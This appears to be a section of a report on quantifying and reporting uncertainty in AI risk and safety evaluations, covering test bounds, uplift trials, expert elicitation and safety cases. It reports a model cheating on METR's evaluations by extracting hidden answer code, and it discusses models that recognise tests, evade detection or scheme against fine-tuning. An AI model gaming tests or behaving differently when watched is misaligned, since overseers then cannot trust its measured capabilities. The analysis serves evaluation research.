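All the ranges so far cover only statistical uncertainty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts. It warns that these bounds hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing the assumptions can change the results substantially.

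The test tasks may differ from the real ones. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks involve a live database with no backup, and none of the 3,000 test tasks do. The test doesn't measure how the agent performs on those 20,000 tasks a year. The agent could fail on every one, and the company would still have calculated a limit of 0.1% from a test with no failures.

The model may also recognise some of the test tasks. If it recognises half of them and behaves carefully on those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only the other 1,500 count, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no limit on its behaviour in real use. Nobody knows the true share, and the company can't work it out from the absence of failures.

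In tests of dangerous skills, testers may also fail to get the model to show what it can do. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but a user who makes 30 attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Adding test items of the same difficulty, with one attempt at each, would narrow the interval around the low score without making it a better guide to what that user could achieve.

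After the runs are complete, evaluators still have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR estimates this from over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

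GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
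| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the first row assumes the first scoring rule, and both of the other estimates lie outside it, so a reader who saw only that row would be too confident that the horizon was below 40 hours. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as instructed. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have, since it can find the answer to a task without being able to do it. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

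METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't capable of fully automating AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a good way to report a test that hasn't worked. The reader learns that the conclusion rests on other evidence and can ask how strong that evidence is. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.)

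METR also took the model's fairly open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. If a developer finds fewer failures in a new model than in the last one, it should therefore say what evidence it has that the behaviour improved and that its ability to detect failures didn't get worse.

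### "No significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

Developers also need to know a model's uplift, which is how much it helps people do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

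The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models gave novices no uplift.

In the trial, novices with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI cuts the success rate by about three-quarters, or that it raises it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. At the upper end, about 17 in 100 novices would succeed instead of 7, an increase that would matter to a biosecurity official.

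The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. This is some evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less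 weight than a planned one, and a report should label it as post hoc.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' success at complex procedures. That conclusion depends on whether a 2.6-fold increase would be substantial. A developer can avoid this argument by stating before a trial how much uplift would change its decision, then checking whether the upper limit falls below that level. If the developer had set that level at a doubling, this trial would have been inconclusive.

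The interval also applies only to what the trial measured. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Two-fifths of those with AI access never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a different measure and got a very different result. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The two studies' results are compatible, because answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. An author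 who cites an uplift figure should say what tasks people did, which models they used and whether the figure compares rates or odds.

An accurate summary of the laboratory trial would be: "Novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it (5.2% versus 6.6%), but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of up to 2.6 times."

### Wording for a system card

The coding-agent company can report its clean test in the same way, giving the count, the limit and the conditions under which the limit holds. Assuming that it picked its 3,000 tasks independently and at random from customers' real work, it could write:

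"We sampled 3,000 tasks at random from customers' June requests and ran each once with the permission check on. The agent caused no unauthorised data loss above $1 million. If future tasks are similar and the agent behaves the same outside tests, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such losses is 1 in 1,000 tasks, or 2,000 losses a year at current use. Our lower estimate of 1 in 1 million tasks rests on other evidence."

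## Reporting estimates that rest on expert judgement and risk models

The coding-agent company's clean test can't rule out 2,000 losses a year, so the company is relying on judgement when it expects only about two. Judgement matters even more for deliberate misuse, because the harm depends on what criminals and their victims do, which tests of the AI system alone can't measure. A developer can publish a label based on a discussion of such a risk, or it can write down how the harm would happen and estimate each part, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls risk modelling. Risk modelling lets readers who disagree say which number they would change, though it doesn't make a guess more accurate.

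### From a test score to a probability of harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes a way to build these models. Modellers start with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method of attack. They use historical records to estimate how much damage such attacks do without AI. Then they choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Once the experts have done this for several levels of difficulty, a developer can use a new system's test score to look up its estimated risk.

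For a cyberattack, the estimate has four parts:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try five times a year to use the coding agent to permanently destroy a company's data. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and each success causes $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year (100 × 5 × 0.0001 × $20 million). If a better agent doubled all four factors, the expected damage would rise sixteenfold, but a developer who looked only at the chance of success would see only a doubling.

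The chance of success is usually the most complicated part, so modellers split it into steps. Here the attacker has to get past the agent's refusals, break into the company's network, avoid detection, and destroy the backups along with the data. Experts should estimate the chance of passing each step assuming the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose one group in ten can pass every step and the rest would fail at any of them. The overall chance of success is then 1 in 10. Experts who assume earlier success would estimate 10% for the first step and 100% for each of the others, because any group that passes the first step passes the rest, and multiplying these estimates gives the correct 1 in 10. If they instead used the success rate across all groups, they would estimate 10% for every step, and multiplying the four rates would wrongly give 1 in 10,000.

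Experts aren't sure of any of these numbers, so they give ranges, and the modellers combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from the range for each part, picking more likely values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a range for the total.

In SaferAI's method, this range covers uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. With an average of $1 million, about 19 years in 20 would pass without damage and the other would usually cost $20 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately because their method probably underestimates risks that come mostly from rare disasters.

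These estimates also make no allowance for routes to harm that the model leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare two defences, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit, which is what most safety claims need.

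### Asking experts for numbers

Attackers rarely publish their success rates, so many of the numbers in a risk model come from experts. SaferAI collects their estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts answer privately, discuss their answers, and answer privately again. The organisers then combine the second set of answers mathematically.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In that step, a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and installs malware there. They told the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. Then they described five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each task, they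 asked what the chance would be if it were the hardest one the group's AI system could solve. The experts thought the AI systems of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The briefing matters because experts can't give comparable answers to a vague question. In this pilot, the experts asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. Two experts misread the question, and the organisers removed their answers. In later work, SaferAI gave experts past cases, base rates and practice in making forecasts.

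The protocol also asked each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level to reduce this. Organisers can then convert the ranges to a common confidence level.

Discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. One expert in the pilot put the chance at 75% for the easiest task, then lowered it to 30% after hearing the others. But discussion can also make estimates converge without making them more accurate. The organisers had split the experts into two groups, and the table shows the answers they published for the fourth task.

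| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first expert | 55% | 60% |
| Group A, second expert | 40% | 55% |
| Group A, third expert | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, first expert | 35% | 33% |
| Group B, second expert | 32% | 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that an AI system this good would help criminals a lot, because many of them have limited technical skills. Group B thought that solving tidy puzzles shows little about how much a system would help with real malware work, which is messier. The average of the five final answers is 48%, but none of the experts gave that estimate. A developer that published only the average would leave out the most useful result, that the experts disagreed about whether the test measured anything relevant.

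A developer that relies on expert estimates should therefore publish the individual answers, with names removed if necessary, along with the experts' reasons and the exact wording of the question. The answer options matter too, as the survey of 16 Anthropic staff showed. The developer should also report how many people it asked and how many answers it used. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people to the pilot and 11 accepted, but only five answers remained for the fourth task after some people dropped out and the organisers excluded two.

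The developer should also disclose its ties to the experts. The pilot's organisers offered $200 to those who could accept it and named the participants who consented to being named, so readers can see that one of them was also an author of the paper. That may be fine in a field with few specialists, but readers should be able to take it into account. Disclosure matters more when the experts work for the company whose product they are rating.

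Developers should also disclose how they combined the experts' answers, because the method can change the result a lot when the probabilities are small. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 25%, the ordinary average is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.6%. The ordinary average gives more weight to the possibility that the more worried expert is right.

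### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), by SaferAI and collaborators, then applied the whole method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compared attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025, and attackers whose AI could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. AI that could solve every task raised it further. None of the four parts of the estimate was consistently the main cause of the increase. In some models AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

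These results depend on very few people. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies required 50 sets of answers from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months, so human experts estimated the effect of AI for only that risk model. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

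In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% lower, the expected damage would be 97% lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

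More strangely, AI reduced the expected damage in two of the other models. The simulated experts said that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $10 million, but the average is $20 million because damage could be far higher. A simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely damage to $11 million, and gives a narrow range with an average of $12 million. The model would then show a 40% fall in expected damage, although the expert thought that AI made the typical attack worse. Authors who report a change in risk should check whether it comes from the best guesses or from the width of the ranges.

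Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the comparisons may help defenders set priorities. They assumed that attackers can use the AI without safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, so a developer can't present such a figure as the risk from its own product, which has safeguards.

Simulated experts are cheap enough to make large risk models practical, and a developer could reasonably use them to find out which numbers matter most. But Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the question and slant their answers. Developers should report simulated answers separately from human ones and never describe both as "expert estimates".

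Murray and colleagues' methodology paper summarises the different choices other researchers have made. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and estimated how much AI lowers the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. Righetti and Halstead estimated how much more likely an epidemic would become if, for instance, AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science students able to make a dangerous virus.

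Nobody has been able to check a model of AI catastrophe against real outcomes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each input within its range and measuring how much the result changes. They also favour building several models with different structures. If the models give different estimates of total risk but the same safeguard helps most in all of them, a developer can choose that safeguard with some confidence, even if it can't defend any of the totals.

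### When the steps move together

Even good estimates of each step can give a misleading total. Suppose experts put each of the four steps in the attack with the coding agent at 10%, and are 70% sure that the true value is between 5% and 20%. If their uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of multiples, they should be 90% sure that it is between about 3.3% and 30%. That is a factor of three either way. (SaferAI uses beta distributions, which can't exceed 100%. The log-normal makes the arithmetic simpler, but any value above 100% has to be cut to 100%.)

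If each of four steps has a median estimated chance of success of 0.1, uncertain by a factor of three, the median chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000 (0.1^4). The range around that median depends on whether the errors in the four estimates are related. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The spread on a log scale grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four steps have twice the spread of one, and the factor of three becomes a factor of nine (3^2). If the errors are fully correlated, the estimates are all too high or all too low, so the spread is four times as large and the factor becomes 81 (3^4).

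The table shows the results, with an intermediate case in which each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The last column is again based on 500 attempts a year and $20 million per success.

| Errors in the four steps | 90% range for the chance of success | Mean | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00001 to 0.0009 | About 2.4 times the median | $2.4 million |
| Partly related | 0.000003 to 0.003 | About 9 times the median | $9 million |
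| Move together | 0.000001 to 0.008 | About 30 times the median | $30 million |

All three rows have the same steps, ranges and median. The company could say with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 in the first row, but not in the other two. The expected damage also differs by more than a factor of ten across the rows, because it depends on the mean, not the median.

Asking for each step's chance "given success so far" doesn't solve this problem. Experts can follow that instruction correctly and still make the same mistake at every step, for example by underestimating how well the agent writes code. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parts as independent and that this "is rarely justified", because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links is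 hard because the number of pairs that could be related grows quickly, from 6 with four steps to 45 with ten.

In SaferAI's simulations, Murray and colleagues address part of the problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert. For example, one expert might put each of four steps at 20% and another might put each at 5%. Multiplying each expert's figures first and then averaging the results gives about 1 in 1,250. Averaging the experts' figures at each step and then multiplying gives about 1 in 4,100, because it ignores the fact that the first expert gave higher figures throughout. Using one expert per run preserves this pattern, but it doesn't correct errors that all the experts share. Modellers can also add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that raises or lowers the probabilities of several steps at once.

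For most AI risk models, no data will show how closely the errors in the estimates are related, so developers have to make an assumption. They should state it and give the result for both independent and correlated errors. The assumption matters little if both results lead to the same decision about releasing the system, but if they don't, developers should tell readers that the decision depends on it.

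### When the evidence is too thin for one probability

Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. One is Lohn, a co-author of Jackson's who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Based on the sides they have seen, they might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, but that figure doesn't show that half of the die is unknown.

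Lohn proposes reporting two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for weighing evidence that lets an expert leave some weight unassigned. *Belief* is the weight of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the weight of the evidence that it won't. For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them is ignorance. When there is no ignorance, both equal the ordinary probability.

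The two numbers can help explain disagreements. In a study of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought that little was known either way. Settling the disagreement would then require examining the evidence against extinction, but nobody could tell this from the two probabilities alone. The reasons the groups gave suggest, however, that their Beliefs differed too.

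The theory runs into difficulty when it is used to combine experts' judgements. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and tries different assumptions about the rest of their weight. Suppose first that they assign it all to "no catastrophe". They then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 (0.15 × 0.2) and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8). The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32 (0.03 + 0.29). Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042 (0.03 ÷ 0.71).

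| What the experts do with the rest of their weight | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign it to "no catastrophe" | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Assign it to "no catastrophe" | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Leave it unassigned | Either | 32% | 100% |

An analyst who knew only that the experts had said "15%" and "20%" could therefore report a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. The rules in the table also assume that the experts have independent evidence. In the last row, Belief is higher than either expert's figure because each expert's evidence adds to the other's. If both had read the same report, the rule would count that report twice.

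Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results, as in a kind of example that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a faulty update caused an outage, and another is 99% sure that an operator did. Each gives the remaining 1% to sabotage, and so rules out the other's explanation. The rule discards everything they disagree about, which leaves sabotage as a certainty. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer, so the example is mostly a reason not to let experts rule out a possibility completely.

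Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives, have the more basic objection that a prior is meant to represent ignorance. Lohn describes a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses one suspect. He says the suspect's probability of guilt is above 80%, but nothing shows how far above. A Bayesian would also use the number of suspects, which Belief leaves out. If there are six suspects and an unreliable witness picks one at random, the Bayesian would add a sixth of the remaining 20% and get about 83%.

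When there is very little evidence, an expert's probability depends almost entirely on the prior. In Lohn's example, an expert assigns a weight of 0.001 to catastrophe and 0.003 against it, leaving 0.996 unassigned. Lohn converts this to a probability of 25% by ignoring the unassigned weight (0.001 ÷ 0.004). Splitting the unassigned weight equally would give about 50%, and splitting it according to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would give about 0.1%. Lohn and a Bayesian could both fairly criticise reporting only "25%", Lohn because it hides this dependence on the prior, and the Bayesian because the expert should choose a prior and defend it.

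A developer also has to decide whether to release its system. If it would go ahead only when the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% don't settle the decision. It could use the Plausibility in every case, but this is close to 100% for anything nobody has studied, including many harmless things. To choose a value between the two, it needs a probability or something very like one.

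For most risk reports, a probability with a wide range and a stated prior is therefore the better choice. It expresses ignorance well enough, readers already know how to use it, and experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief. But developers can still answer two questions that Lohn recommends, in plain words and without using the theory: how strong is the evidence that the harm will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Suppose the coding-agent company puts the probability of a destructive attack at 1 in 10,000 per attempt, but has no record of a successful attack and has never hired anyone to try one. Its evidence is weak in both directions, and readers should trust the estimate much less than if skilled testers had spent months trying and failed.

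## Allowing for error in the safety argument itself

A safety case or risk model may contain a mistake that its authors haven't noticed, and the probability they publish doesn't allow for it. Suppose a developer concludes that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The developer has shown only that this is the chance if its argument is sound. Readers also need to know how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how dangerous the model would be in that case.

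### The sound-or-flawed formula

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) put these together in one formula, where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is":

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05. This is about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times the headline figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so cutting the headline figure from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the total by only 0.2%.

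A flaw in the argument removes a reason for thinking the model safe but doesn't make the model dangerous. P(harm | flawed) is therefore the risk a sensible person would assign without relying on the argument.

Even a proof that harm is impossible only makes P(harm | sound), the probability of harm if the argument is sound, zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a scientist who spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were a one in a million chance of a flaw in the physics, and a one in a million chance of disaster given that flaw, the total probability would be about 10^−12, and the 10^−40 would add almost nothing to it.

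To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that is a minimum for the rate of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

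Expensive safety assessments also go wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the problem isn't human wickedness.

AI developers' short track record already includes a flaw of this kind. Anthropic's February 2026 rating for known weapons assumed that filters were on when they were off for many contractors' chats. One known flaw among four ratings is too little data to estimate a rate, but a developer that put its own chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 would need to justify that figure.

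It can be easier to estimate the chance of a flaw in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The theory might be that an AI system which fails at a task in tests will also fail at it in use, and the model might be an account of how an attacker would proceed. If the developer gives the theory a 97% chance of being correct, the model 98% and the calculations 99.9%, the chance that the argument is sound is about 95%. Checking the calculations again would achieve very little, because they are already the least doubtful part.

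Allowing for a flaw in the argument raises a risk estimate of one in a million, because almost any plausible value of P(harm | flawed) is higher than that. It could just as well lower a moderate estimate such as 10%. The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, however much work the developer does, but Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument can reduce it a lot. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of a flaw, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the total risk in the example falls from 5 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40,000.

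### Assuming the worst when a claim fails

P(harm | flawed) is usually the hardest number to estimate. Safety engineers can avoid estimating it by assuming that failure is certain whenever a claim is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, apply this to systems that must work on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If an engineer has confidence 1 − *x* that the chance of failure per demand is at most *y*, then:

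P(failure on the next demand) ≤ *y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The doubt, *x*, usually makes up most of the bound. An engineer who is 95% confident in a one in a million claim can guarantee only that the chance is below about 5%. Bishop and colleagues wanted to test a habit they had met in practice, in which an engineer who is 99% sure that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 claims 1 in 1,000 "to be on the safe side". That engineer's bound is about 1 in 100, ten times higher than the claim. To justify 1 in 1,000, the engineer would need to be 99.91% confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

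This kind of reasoning arose in the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody established how confident the regulators were in the figure, or how confident they needed to be. Tests after licensing did support the 1 in 1,000 figure.

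The bound becomes much more useful after some failure-free operation, because a system that has worked many times can't be one that always fails. The worst remaining case is a flaw just rare enough not to have caused a failure yet. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. The bound is 105 in 10,000 before any testing and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 demands without a failure.

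The same method works for the coding agent. Suppose that, before testing, the company is 95% confident that the agent destroys customers' data at most once per million tasks. The bound is then about 5% per task, or 100,000 losses a year, which is too high to be useful. After 3,000 clean tasks, it falls to about 7 per million, or 15 losses a year, compared with 2,000 from the test alone. A clean test can therefore support a much lower bound when combined with well-founded prior confidence, provided that the tasks are representative and the company would notice every failure.

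Developers can't do this for a catastrophe without a series of representative trials to count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) argues that the method's result is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. Anyone who finds it too pessimistic can supply a different belief and defend it. Bishop and colleagues concede that their own version is too pessimistic in one respect, because the figure can never fall below *y* however long the system runs without failing. An engineer who believes there is some chance that the system has no faults can avoid this limit.

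### Claims, evidence and defeaters

These formulas need a figure for confidence in the argument, and Assurance 2.0 is one method for examining the argument closely enough to estimate that figure. Safety researchers proposed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore asks authors to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument, and to record what they find.

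The coding-agent company might claim that its permission check prevents unauthorised deletions, and offer its 3,000 clean tasks as evidence. It also needs a side-claim, which states a condition that must hold for the evidence to support the claim, such as "the check runs on every task". A defeater can undermine this argument in several places. A log of a deletion that got past the check would contradict the claim. Finding that no test task involved a live database would weaken the evidence. If the agent could recognise tests, the evidence might be accurate but still not support the claim.

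In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case has stood up to challenge, and what risks remain. The people writing a case must respond to each defeater (a reason to doubt part of the case) by refuting it, changing the system or the argument to deal with it, or showing that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Until they do, the claim in doubt and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported, even if average confidence in the rest of the case is high.

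They also ask how much the evidence changed confidence in the claim. If the company was 95% sure of a claim before a test and 96% sure afterwards, its high confidence mostly came from something other than the test. One measure of this change is log(P(claim | evidence) / P(claim)), which is zero when the evidence leaves the probability unchanged. A different kind of evidence usually adds more than repeating the same test.

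### A trial on a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on a published template for a cyber safety case. The template is for arguing that an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring for them.

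Barrett and colleagues expanded one part of this, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim depends on three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the company switches the system off within one more. Including side-claims, this small fragment has seven elements that need a probability.

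| Step | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 60% | 80% |
| Revise the safety case | 90% | 90% |
| Switch the system off | 80% | 70% |
| Combine the three steps without delay | None needed | 80% |

These figures are invented to show the method. Multiplying all seven gives about 17%. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts (40%, 20% and so on) and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the total is 150%, so confidence is zero. For either calculation to give 95% for the fragment, each element would need about 99.3%, and a complete safety case has many more than seven elements. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures when the evidence is a judgement about, for example, whether executives would switch off a profitable system.

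The calculation was more useful for deciding what to investigate. One defeater was that past attacks had gone undetected for weeks, and another was that managers under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. With the invented figures, refuting the first would raise confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, and refuting the second would raise it to 20%. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by this effect, how likely they are to be right, and how much effort they would take to investigate. They put defeaters that challenge the argument's logic first, regardless of score.

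Barrett and colleagues also wanted a repeatable way to get the probabilities, so they chose a Delphi panel, which works like the IDEA protocol except that the experts see a summary of everyone's answers instead of discussing them. They had no human experts, so they had the language model GPT-4o mini play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the answers came close together. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the Metaculus website, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

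The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten repeat runs gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and 50 copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The method also gives more weight to simulated experts whose answers change least between rounds, whether they are knowledgeable or just stubborn. Good calibration on general questions doesn't show that the panel can tell a serious defeater from a minor one, and seven estimates within 11 points of each other suggest that it may not. Barrett and colleagues present the method as preliminary and expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

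The trial also exposed a problem that no panel can solve. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer that accepts some remaining doubt about its monitoring must assess the risk from that doubt. But the monitoring is meant to catch attacks that nobody can foresee, so nobody can say much about how likely or harmful missed attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage from whatever happens.

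### Presenting confidence to decision-makers

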